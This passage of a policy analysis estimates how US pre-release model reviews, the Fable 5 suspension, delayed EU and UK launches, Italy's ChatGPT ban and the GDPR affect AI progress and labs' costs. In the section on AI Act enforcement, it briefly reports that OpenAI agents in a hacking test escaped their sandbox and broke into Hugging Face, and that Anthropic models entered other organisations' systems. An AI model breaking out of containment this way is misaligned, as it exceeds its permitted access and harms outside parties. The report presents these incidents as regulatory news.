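| Internal research | Foreign staff barred from both models | No reported restriction |
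| Best model on public sale meanwhile | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro, then Fable 5 from 1 July |

The public lost little in either case. For the last five days of June, customers could buy neither company's newest model. But the best model on sale, GPT-5.5 Pro, was at most 0.8 ECI points behind Fable 5, or about three weeks of normal progress. For GPT-5.6, thirteen days of normal progress is half a point.

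Neither delay lowered the capability frontier, because Fable 5 had already set it. Much of Fable 5's capability also predated its release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that Anthropic described the model as similar to Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had announced in April and judged too dangerous for general release.

Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, speculated that people who fear advanced AI might welcome the order because it could slow development (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). To do that, the order would have had to interfere with research inside the company. It could have done so because it applied to foreign employees. No American state law in force, nor Executive Order 14409, bars a lab's own researchers from using a model.

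How much progress Anthropic lost depends on how many of its researchers are foreign nationals, which the company has not said. Those researchers went without the underlying model for fourteen days, until the exemption for Mythos 5. METR's estimates imply that Anthropic would work about 37% more slowly with no AI help. If half of its researchers are foreign nationals, the company lost about two and a half days of progress (14 × 0.37 × 0.5), or a tenth of an ECI point. The actual loss was probably smaller, because METR measured the effect of stronger models in the autumn, and in June the affected staff still had Opus 4.8.

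With the same assumptions, permanently barring half the researchers from every new model would make Anthropic's progress about 18% slower. Mayer Brown warns that a broad reading of the letter could require licences wherever foreign employees develop or maintain AI infrastructure. That might keep some engineers from building the next model, which would slow progress more than losing access to an AI assistant. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the letter would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to return to China. That could slow American labs over several years, though global frontier progress would slow less if the researchers joined Chinese labs.

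The later releases show no obvious setback. The Anthropic models that METR credited with the company's later acceleration finished training between July and October, so the earliest was probably already in training during the suspension. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, eight weeks after GPT-5.6 reached the public. From Fable 5 on 9 June to Astra, the public frontier rose by 3.5 points in 86 days, or just under 15 points a year. This rate matches the earlier trend, but it is a weak test because a one-point change in either score would shift the annual rate by about four points, and voluntary pauses by labs also fell within those months.

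The suspension could also have affected Anthropic's funding. Kahn suggested that it could make investors less enthusiastic about the company's planned stock market listing. The listing went ahead in November, according to thezvi in *AI #195*, though Anthropic may still have raised less than it would have without the suspension.

### The arithmetic of a 30-day review

The delay from a review depends on when it starts. If a lab hands over a model s days before it planned to release it, and the review lasts 30 days, the release slips by

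delay = max(0, 30 − s)

A lab that hands the model over on the planned release day delays the release by the full 30 days. Handing it over three weeks earlier, while the lab is still testing its own safeguards, cuts the delay to nine days, and handing it over 30 days earlier avoids any delay.

The tested version has to resemble the released one, which is difficult because a model can improve in its last weeks of training and developers often finish the safeguards last. Reviewers who start early may test a version that differs too much from the release, but waiting for the final version leaves less time for testing to overlap with the developer's own work. They could measure an early version's hacking ability first and test the safeguards near the end. Executive Order 14409 allows part of this, since developers can ask about a model still under development.

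The table shows what happens to a series of models if each faces a full 30-day review with no overlap. It assumes a new generation every 26 weeks and growth of 14 ECI points a year without the review.

| What waits during each review | First release late by | Fourth release late by | Growth in frontier capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the release | 30 days | 30 days | 14 points a year |
| Release, and researchers lose all AI help | 30 days | 63 days | 13.2 points a year |
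| Release, and all work on the next model | 30 days | 120 days | 12 points a year |

In the first row, the lab builds the second model while officials test the first. Every release therefore comes 30 days late, and the public frontier stays 1.2 points lower than it would be without testing. Epoch AI's routine revisions change scores by nearly as much.

In the last row, each generation takes 212 days instead of 182, so the public frontier is four months late by the fourth release. With 11-week generations, the same 30-day stop would cut the lab's pace by 28%.

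The middle row uses METR's figures again. Researchers without AI help would lose about 11 days of progress in each review. Most could still use the previous model, so this row also overstates the loss.

Executive Order 14409 belongs in the first row. It provides for government access before a model goes to partners, but does not stop the developer from using the model to build the next one. Even the first row gives a maximum, because a lab that plans ahead can run the review alongside its own tests. A review could also save time if officials would otherwise step in after the launch, as they did with Fable 5. OpenAI accepted the limited preview partly for a similar reason. Two cases are too few to show whether a reviewed model is less likely to be suspended later.

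### Whether the testers can keep up

A 30-day limit is realistic only if the government has enough testers. The US institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST, CAISSI's parent agency, was still running the center as acting director.

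The Associated Press also reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and that officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office. Congress had begun asking in August why the center's reports on AI systems had stopped appearing. On 24 November the center did request comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring the extra ability that people gain from AI. The guide covers methods and does not replace test results on particular models.

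The $10 million understates what the government can bring to a review. Executive Order 14409 gives the decision on covered models to the NSA, which has its own hacking specialists and a secret budget. But the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources agencies would have for building the benchmark. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 during the eighteen-day suspension. That was a fairly narrow job on a model the government had already examined.

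How much a shortage of government testers delays new frontier models depends on whether developers need approval to release them. Suppose four labs each submit four models a year, and the government can review only one at a time, taking 30 days for each. That is 480 days of work a year, so the backlog grows by 115 days each year. If every release needed approval, the wait for release would keep growing even though each review still took 30 days. With a voluntary window of at most 30 days, a developer can release the model when the window ends, so a shortage of testers would make reviews shallower but add hardly any delay.

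The order in which governments test also affects how long a release is delayed. Washington has asked to test new models before the British institute does. If both test at the same time, the delay equals the longer test. If Britain starts only after a full 30-day American review and takes two weeks, the delay is 44 days. A lab unwilling to wait that long would have to give the British institute less time, although it is the larger of the two.

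Building a good test can take much longer than running it. The British institute spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, and the institute said the test "was solved the first time we used it", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Five months is most of a 26-week model generation. If a law allowed a model's release only after it had failed a suitable test of dangerous skills, developers could have to wait for someone to build the test, and a 30-day limit on the review would not shorten that wait.

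## Releases delayed or withheld in the EU and the UK

The US government held back two companies' models in June 2026. In Europe, developers usually make that decision themselves. They launch a model in the United States and offer it to Europeans later or not at all, often blaming European law. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, published a count of these cases that same month.

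### The GovAI count

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares each European launch with the American one. For models that reached Europe late or never, it uses public sources to judge the most likely reason. The report has not been formally peer reviewed.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
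| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 71 days (web app only) | None |

GovAI counts 68 delays and non-releases. That total seems to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 come to about 41 and 26. A model delayed in both would then be counted twice. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 cases mainly to regulation. It attributes nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

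The main legal obstacle was data protection, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video ran into more trouble than text models. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, and GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models.

Only one delay involved the best model available at the time. In the spring of 2024, EU customers waited 71 days for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though software developers in the EU could use the model through its API as soon as Americans could. Epoch AI estimates that progress before April 2024 averaged 8 points a year, so EU users of the app missed about 1.6 points of progress during the delay.

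Delays also became rarer. GovAI found no publicly released model that reached either market late in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that companies now have more reason to sell everywhere, that their legal departments have improved, and that regulators have made the rules clearer. After the US suspension of Fable 5, it said that American national security policy may be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

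GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. In *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could still create barriers.

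### Whether the law was the real reason

A company that is short of chips has a motive to blame a regulator, because the excuse does it no harm and may bring political pressure on the rule. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) listed OpenAI's video tool Sora, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta's AI assistant and Apple's AI features as launches that European law had held up. GovAI is more careful, since it looks for other causes and finds some, but its findings still depend on what companies disclose.

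Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, shows how hard it can be to judge whether a law caused a delay. In June 2026 Apple announced that the assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law meant to stop the largest technology platforms from locking out rivals. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman called the choice "Apple's and Apple's only", saying that nothing in the DMA forbids new products. According to MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026), he added that Apple had asked for an exemption from its duty to make its products work with competitors' products.

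Both accounts can be true, because the DMA allows the launch but attaches a condition that Apple would rather not meet. The launch pattern suggests that the law mattered. Apple released the assistant in the UK, which is outside the DMA (ITPro, *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*), and Mac owners in the EU can use it too. But the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman, cited in SMARTmania's *Těšíte se na Siri AI?*, believes that Apple is holding the assistant back to pressure the Commission. A researcher who had to name one primary cause could defend either regulation or commercial choice.

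GovAI's main finding would hold even if a quarter of the 56 cases attributed to regulation were really commercial choices, because regulation would still account for 42 of the 68 cases. The comparison between the EU and the UK is less reliable. The EU has 24 official languages, so a model with weak support for languages other than English would come late to the EU but not the UK, even if enforcement were the same in both.

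The count also covers only four companies, leaving out xAI, Microsoft, Apple and every Chinese lab. Meta's high rate raises the average, so the combined EU rate for the other three must have been below 11%. Because the count uses the United States as its baseline, it misses any case in which a company held a model back everywhere until it was ready for Europe. Such a delay would matter more for the frontier than a late European launch.

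### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection agency banned ChatGPT over concerns about consent and privacy. The ban lasted about a month. Because it was sudden and covered one country, economists could compare Italy with its neighbours.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after ChatGPT was blocked in Italy, then recovered. Over the same period, searches and traffic rose for tools that get around such blocks, including the anonymity network Tor. Output may therefore have recovered because programmers regained access, not because they managed well without ChatGPT.

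Researchers also looked at how investors reacted. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared the share prices of companies whose work generative AI could affect a lot with those of companies it could affect less. The more exposed Italian companies did about 8.7% worse during the ban, according to the investment firm Mirova's summary of the research, which has the same title. That is a large effect for a month without one chatbot, and it would include the effect of any other bad news that hit those companies in the same weeks. Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023) presents the result as evidence of how much the technology is worth to business.

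Delayed and withheld releases are losses to a model's users. OpenAI built its models outside Italy, and Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT did not end GPT-4's long lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if talks fail (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

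Compliance was incomplete on the first day of enforcement. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that 20 of the training data summaries that developers must publish were missing, and that some of the others were very hard to locate. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one.

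The Commission then turned to accidents during testing. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organizations' systems. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

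By mid-October the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents but had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. On 6 November it asked them more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which were in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that formal investigations were possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

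Whether the AI Act covers these incidents is disputed (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepted the exclusion for testing before release but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. If the EU's courts agreed, labs would have to consider European law when they tested unreleased models, wherever the test took place. They would probably respond by isolating their tests better, which they already had good reason to do, so it would be hard to tell how much of any delay came from the law.

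### The assistants that came late

Since August, the notable European delays have involved assistants that carry out tasks for their users. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) gives the dates for Muse, Dots and Claude Duet.

| Assistant | Launch | Availability in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 8 September | Not yet open to consumers by 3 December |
| Siri AI (Apple) | September | UK at launch; in the EU on Macs, not on iPhones or iPads |
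| Dots (OpenAI) | Late September | EU and UK from 2 December |
| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | 21 October, as a preview | Not yet open to consumers by 3 December |

In Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026), Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an antitrust think tank, attributes the delays to the EU's strict technology laws. That explanation fits Siri AI better than Dots. Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026) is dated 2 December, so British subscribers seem to have waited for Dots as long as EU subscribers did, although neither the DMA nor the AI Act applies in Britain. Data protection law could explain the wait in both places.

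A shortage of chips could also delay European releases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems* that demand for GPT-6 Astra was so high in September that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Each Dots agent runs on its own virtual computer, and OpenAI released Dots in Europe on the same day it opened the product to subscribers on the $20 plan. Added capacity might explain that timing even if there was no legal obstacle. European buyers of Astra did have one problem specific to them in September, because OpenAI offered no EU data zone, an option to have their data processed inside the EU.

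### Whether a late European release can slow the frontier

None of these delays stopped a lab's own researchers from using its models. A late European launch could still slow frontier progress indirectly, by reducing the money, people or data available for the next model.

Revenue is the easiest of these to estimate. Europe accounted for nearly 27% of Apple's sales in the company's last financial year, according to Euronext's *EU says it held constructive talks*. Labs do not publish a comparable figure, so this estimate assumes the same share for them. If every European customer stopped paying for 71 days, the length of the wait for Claude 3 Opus, a lab would lose about 5% of a year's revenue (0.27 × 71 ÷ 365). If its research spending fell by the same 5%, the parameters from the French patent study would imply a loss of 0.4 to 0.6 ECI points that year.

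Almost no European customers would stop paying, because the older models would still be on sale. If one in ten did, the loss would be about 0.05 points. Even this estimate assumes that every leading lab delayed its launch, that the French parameters hold for AI labs, and that labs cannot borrow or raise money to cover the gap. A lab that is turning customers away, as OpenAI was in September, loses even less, because it can use the same chips to serve Americans or run experiments.

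A fine of 3% of turnover, taken from research in the same way, would reduce progress by 0.2 to 0.3 points in a single year. Permanently losing the European market would cut a lab's revenue by 27% and slow its progress by 15% to 22%, or 2 to 3 points a year. The frontier would slow by less if a rival complied and took over the customers. The threat of a recall is therefore more likely to change how a lab behaves than to cut its income, since almost any lab would accept costly conditions to keep so large a market. Those conditions could affect development, for example by requiring more tests before a model is used.

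The effect on talent looks smaller. A lab's engineers in London or Paris can use its models without waiting for the public launch. Programmers outside the labs might learn more slowly without the newest tools, though the Italian programmers returned to their usual output within days. Some founders might move to the United States, but they would still contribute to the frontier from there. British customers have never had to wait for the top-ranked model, so late releases cannot have done much harm to AI research in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

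Labs can also learn from data on how people use their products, and they get less of it when Europeans cannot use a model. For ordinary chat the loss is probably trivial. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*, and would still have about a billion if it lost 200 million Europeans. The lost data could matter more for assistants such as Dots, which are new and carry out long tasks that developers have few records of.

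Restrictions on training data, however, apply before a model exists. If a lab removed Europeans' personal data from a model to sell it in the EU, the version sold to Americans would lack the data too. A lab that withholds the model from Europe can still train on that data. Some of the delays GovAI counted may therefore be cases in which data protection law changed where a company sold its model but not how the company trained it.

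## What the GDPR did to data-intensive firms

Data protection law was the main legal obstacle behind the late European releases that GovAI counted. The most important such law, the GDPR, is several years older than any law written for AI, so economists have had time to measure its effects on companies' computing, funding, products and profits. They did not measure AI capability, but their results can still show how large a burden a technology law places on companies, which companies bear it and whether it lasts.

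### Why economists can measure the GDPR

The GDPR took effect across the EU on 25 May 2018, but American companies without European customers could ignore it. Researchers can therefore use difference-in-differences, with American firms as the control group. Each group contains thousands of firms, whereas AI laws cover a handful of labs. The start date also separates the periods before and after compliance fairly well. The EU had passed the law two years earlier, but in a 2018 survey only 10% of firms expected to comply before the deadline.

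A company needs a legal basis to use personal data, such as the person's consent or the company's legitimate interest. It must also protect the data, keep records of how it uses them, report breaches, and answer people's requests to see or delete their data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. Some of the compliance cost is fixed, such as the salary of a data protection officer, and some grows with the amount of data.

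Johnson (2024) reviewed the first five years of research and concluded that the GDPR raised firms' costs, lowered their revenue, sped up exit from the market and slowed entry. Most findings point in these directions, but the size of the effects is much less certain.

### Storage and computing

The most convincing study, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), uses seven years of billing records from a large cloud provider for a sample of 37,304 firms. It compares firms that used only European data centres with firms that used only American ones, matching them by industry and by how heavily they had used the cloud before the law.

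European and American firms had followed the same trend until 2018. In the first year after the GDPR, European firms stored 13% less data than the comparison with American firms predicted, and in the second year 26% less. Their use of computing was 8% and then 15% below the prediction. Because these figures are relative, European firms may still have been adding data, but more slowly than American firms.

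The fall in computing is more surprising, because the GDPR regulates data and hardly mentions processors. To explain it, Demirer and colleagues modelled how firms combine the two:

I = (ωC^ρ + αD^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here I is the useful information a firm produces, C is computing, D is data, and ω and α are weights. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily a firm can replace one input with the other. The estimates of σ range from 0.32 in manufacturing to 0.44 in software. If data become 10% more expensive relative to computing, a firm uses only 3% to 4% less data for each hour of computing, so it mostly cuts back on both.

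The model also estimates the cost increase that would explain what firms did. The table shows the second-year change in use and the estimated change in costs.

| Industry | Data stored | Computing used | Cost of data | Total variable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | −25% | −15% | +28% | +0.6% |
| Services | −18% | −10% | +20% | +0.2% |
| Manufacturing | −40% | −32% | +15% | +0.1% |

Across all three industries, the cost of data rose by 22%, but total costs barely increased. Data account for only 23% of firms' combined spending on data and computing, which is itself a small part of the cost of making most products. Across the EU, the increase still comes to €18.1 billion a year, excluding fixed costs and any innovation that firms gave up.

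The billing records would miss any data that firms moved to another cloud provider or to their own servers. But Demirer and colleagues got similar results for firms that used only this provider, and for start-ups, which rarely own servers, so the estimate looks sound for the firms it covers. It does not cover multinationals, because only some of their data fall under the GDPR and they can shift work between continents.

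### Venture investment

Investors seem to have reacted faster than firms. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) covers 21,726 funding deals in the EU and the United States between July 2017 and September 2018. After the GDPR took effect, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. Ventures less than three years old lost the most.

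Together, the two percentages imply that European technology ventures lost about half their funding. Such a large effect is hard to believe of a privacy law, and the estimate is probably noisy. The data cover only four months after the law began to apply, too few to distinguish a pause from a lasting fall. About a fifth of the deals lacked an amount or a funding type. A few very large deals also dominate the totals. The average European deal raised about $22 million, but the median was only $1.42 million.

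The peer-reviewed version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), added the rest of the world as a second comparison and still found a fall in investment in European tech ventures. The effect was much weaker between the law's passage in 2016 and its start in 2018. It was strongest for ventures that were new, built on data or selling to consumers. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, reported in *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* that the fall appeared within a year of enforcement. A DCI press release on the same research reported 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal. The decline is thus fairly robust, but its size depends on the data and the period.

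Later work suggests one way this may have happened. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* that American investors less often led European funding rounds or funded them alone after the GDPR. A lead investor usually examines the company and sets the terms for the others, so a start-up that loses one may lose expertise as well as money. In completed rounds, the lead investors were also closer to the companies they funded.

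### Apps

The largest estimate of harm comes from a study of the Google Play Store. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%. Using that drop in a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

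Such a large loss is possible because nobody can predict which apps will succeed. A developer builds an app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of development. The GDPR raised the cost and, by restricting targeted advertising, lowered the expected revenue, so developers dropped the ideas that looked weakest. If their forecasts had been accurate, users would have lost little. But the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, which suggests that developers also abandoned apps that would have succeeded.

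Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google, rather than the GDPR, had removed most of the missing apps. In December 2017 Google announced a minimum technical standard for apps, then carried out the first large clean-up in the store's ten-year history. The decline began about eight weeks before the GDPR applied, when 116,654 apps vanished in a single day in late March 2018. Apple already removed outdated apps regularly, and its store showed no similar drop. Europe also produced less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had driven out a third of the world's apps.

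Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes and judged that they came too early or too late to explain the spike, but the Oxford researchers think Janßen's team missed the clean-up. The dispute is hard to settle without a control group, and Janßen's team could find few apps to serve as one because the GDPR covers any app with European users.

Their survey of 650 German developers in October 2019 gives more direct evidence. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished one. The survey left out developers who had quit altogether. The GDPR therefore probably removed some apps and discouraged others, though far fewer than a third of the store. Counting apps also gives an abandoned game clone the same weight as a popular messaging service, so even a correct count would be a poor measure of lost innovation.

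### Profits and research spending

A widely quoted estimate of the GDPR's effect on profits did not hold up when the paper was revised. The working paper, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), used data on patenting firms in 61 countries and measured each firm's exposure to the GDPR by the share of its industry's output that went to the EU. It estimated that exposed firms' profits fell by 8% and their sales by 2%. Small technology companies lost almost twice the average share of their profits, while large ones such as Google and Facebook showed no significant loss.

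The published version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), covers 276,638 firms in 31 countries. It counts only sales to households, excludes EU firms and adjusts for changes in European demand. With these revisions, the average effect on profits is no longer distinguishable from zero. Among information and communication companies, greater exposure to European consumers was associated with 2.1% lower profits and no change in sales.

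Frey and Presidente do not claim that the GDPR necessarily caused even this smaller loss. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, April 2026) still repeats the older figures of 8% and 2%, though it otherwise warns against generalizing from the GDPR.

The remaining cost seems to have been mostly a one-off. Exposed companies reported higher exceptional expenses but no increase in operating expenses, which fits a single overhaul of computer systems. The effect on profits was no longer significant from 2019, but this evidence is thin because 2019 supplied only about 5% of the observations and 2020 almost none.

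The companies that relied most on digital imports from the EU spent more on research after 2018 and filed more patents on privacy technology, but their total number of patents did not change detectably. They seem to have redirected research towards compliance. Judged by research spending alone, the law would appear to have helped innovation.

The GDPR is also associated with less radical and more incremental innovation, according to work by Blind, Niebel and Rammer that Frey and Presidente cite. The French 50-employee rule had the opposite effect, discouraging minor inventions but not the most cited patents. A company can cross a size threshold to pursue a big invention, but it may not be able to build a new kind of product without the necessary personal data. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen suggest that uncertainty about how to comply may also have played a part.

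### Concentration among web vendors

Most websites rely on outside vendors for advertising, traffic statistics and similar tools, and many of these vendors collect visitors' data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that after the GDPR, websites shared less data with vendors and the vendor market became more concentrated. Chen and colleagues link this to their finding that large technology companies avoided the losses in profit.

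A website that wants to reduce its legal risk has a reason to drop the vendors it knows least about and keep those with large legal departments. Janßen and colleagues report that the reduction in vendors was temporary. Greater concentration weakens competition, but it need not slow improvement in the best product on the market, because the vendors that gain share may have the most money for research.

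### Spillovers between Europe and America

The GDPR affected American firms in two ways. All the comparisons between the two continents assume that it had no effect on those firms, so both effects bias the results, in opposite directions.

The GDPR covers the data of people in the EU, so an American start-up with European customers must comply. In the months before the deadline, Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple also tightened the rules on their platforms, which many American ventures depend on. If the law raised costs for both European and American firms, comparing the two groups understates the damage.

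Investment can also move from Europe to the United States. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin. European funding falls by $10 million and American funding rises by $10 million, so a difference-in-differences estimate would show a loss of $20 million, even though worldwide funding is unchanged. Europe does lose $10 million, but the move slows the global technological frontier only if the Berlin company would have used the money better.

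### How frontier labs differ from these firms

Frontier labs are much richer than the firms that suffered most. In the studies that compare firms by size, small firms generally did worse. Demirer and colleagues found that the cost of data rose less at larger firms. Frey and Presidente found that profits fell mainly at small companies, though their data include few small companies.

One survey put the compliance cost for the largest companies at $70 million. That would be 0.8% of the roughly $9 billion that OpenAI probably spent on research computing in 2025. If all of it came out of research, the parameters from the French patent study would imply a loss of less than a tenth of an ECI point in one year.

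Most leading labs are also outside the EU, while Demirer and colleagues studied firms that operated only inside it. The technology companies in Frey and Presidente's study, which sell to European consumers from elsewhere, are more like these labs. Their profits fell by about 2%, though they may have recovered within a year or two, and their sales did not change. Profit is a weak guide to how regulation affects labs that depend on investors, but the unchanged sales matter because sales revenue pays for chips.

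The investment studies apply less well to frontier AI because the GDPR gave investors a reason to favour American ventures over European ones, which could have benefited a lab in San Francisco.

The hardest difference to judge is what limits a lab's progress. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the GDPR acts like a tax on data, and the tax was smaller for firms that depend more on computing. If data make up 5% of what a lab spends on data and computing together, a 22% rise in the cost of data would raise the combined bill by about 1.1%. If every leading lab were in that position and took the money out of its research budget, progress would slow by roughly a tenth of an ECI point a year. No lab publishes the true share, which may be higher than 5% because labs pay experts to write training tasks.

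A law that makes some data unavailable at any price does not act like a tax. In the cloud study, data and computing are poor substitutes for each other, so a lab that lost an essential kind of data could not make up for it with more chips. Whether personal data are essential depends on the skill. They matter little for programming and mathematics, the source of most of the recent gains on the ECI, because facts about individuals do not help a model solve those problems.

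Personal data matter more for voice, video and assistants that manage someone's email, which fits the pattern in GovAI's count of late releases. A strict reading of data protection law could therefore hold back some products substantially while leaving the ECI almost unchanged. It could do more damage if it forced labs to filter personal details out of all web text, because filtering also removes useful text and takes staff time. The size of that effect can't be estimated from the cloud study, because Demirer and colleagues did not see what kind of data the firms kept.

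The duties also differ in timing. A company could rebuild its systems once for the GDPR and then mostly maintain them, which may be why the effect on profits faded. An AI law that required an assessment of every model would impose compliance costs again with each new one. The cloud study also gives reason to doubt that companies adapt quickly, because the drop in stored data doubled between the first year and the second.

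### European start-ups and labs that never formed

The findings apply best to young European companies that build or adapt AI models with personal data. These companies resemble the ventures that lost funding, and they lack the legal staff and revenue of a large lab. A 2020 study of AI start-ups, most of them American, by Bessen and colleagues, which Frey and Presidente cite, found that those with European customers were significantly more likely to create a job for GDPR issues or move resources to them. A ten-person start-up that assigns one engineer to compliance gives up a tenth of its staff time. An earlier study by Martin and colleagues, which Frey and Presidente also cite, found that the GDPR led some start-ups to abandon products and restricted their access to data for developing AI.

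In the figures that Tomić and Dragičević collected, AI patenting grew faster among EU applicants than among American ones, so patent data show no obvious collapse in European AI research. But their 2016–20 baseline already includes more than two years under the GDPR, and a patent count does not measure how many start-ups never got as far as an invention.

A law like the GDPR would most plausibly slow the frontier by preventing companies from forming, and the app study suggests why. OpenAI and Anthropic were once young companies whose success was hard to predict. If a law discourages half of a region's start-ups, some of them might have become leading labs. Suppose Europe would otherwise have produced a tenth of the world's serious attempts to build a frontier lab, and regulation halved that number. The world would then have 5% fewer attempts, and the frontier would be lower only if one of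 the missing labs would have led it or pushed the leaders to work faster. Europe's own chance of having such a lab would fall by half.

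## Compliance costs and the advantage of the leading labs

The GDPR was hardest on small companies, and critics expect laws on frontier models to have the same effect. Some also make the entrenchment argument, that the leading labs want these laws because rivals would find the cost harder to bear. This is separate from the claim that regulation slows the frontier, though politicians often make both at once. Both depend on compliance costs, which few people have tried to estimate.

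### The estimates

Official analyses mostly count the government's own spending. When the California Legislature reviewed SB 53 in August 2025, the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly on eight staff. The legislative analysis has no estimate of developers' costs. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected a much stricter proposed ballot measure to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. Companies would reimburse the state, partly through assessments of up to 0.5% of their Californian revenue. The office was uncertain how the measure would affect companies' research decisions.

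*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates the time needed to comply with the RAISE bill, which then still required outside audits. Rinehart, who opposed the bill, gave it to several language models and asked how many hours a frontier developer would need. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year afterwards. These are guesses, because a language model can't know how a lab organizes its work, and Rinehart takes their wide range as a sign that compliance costs are uncertain.

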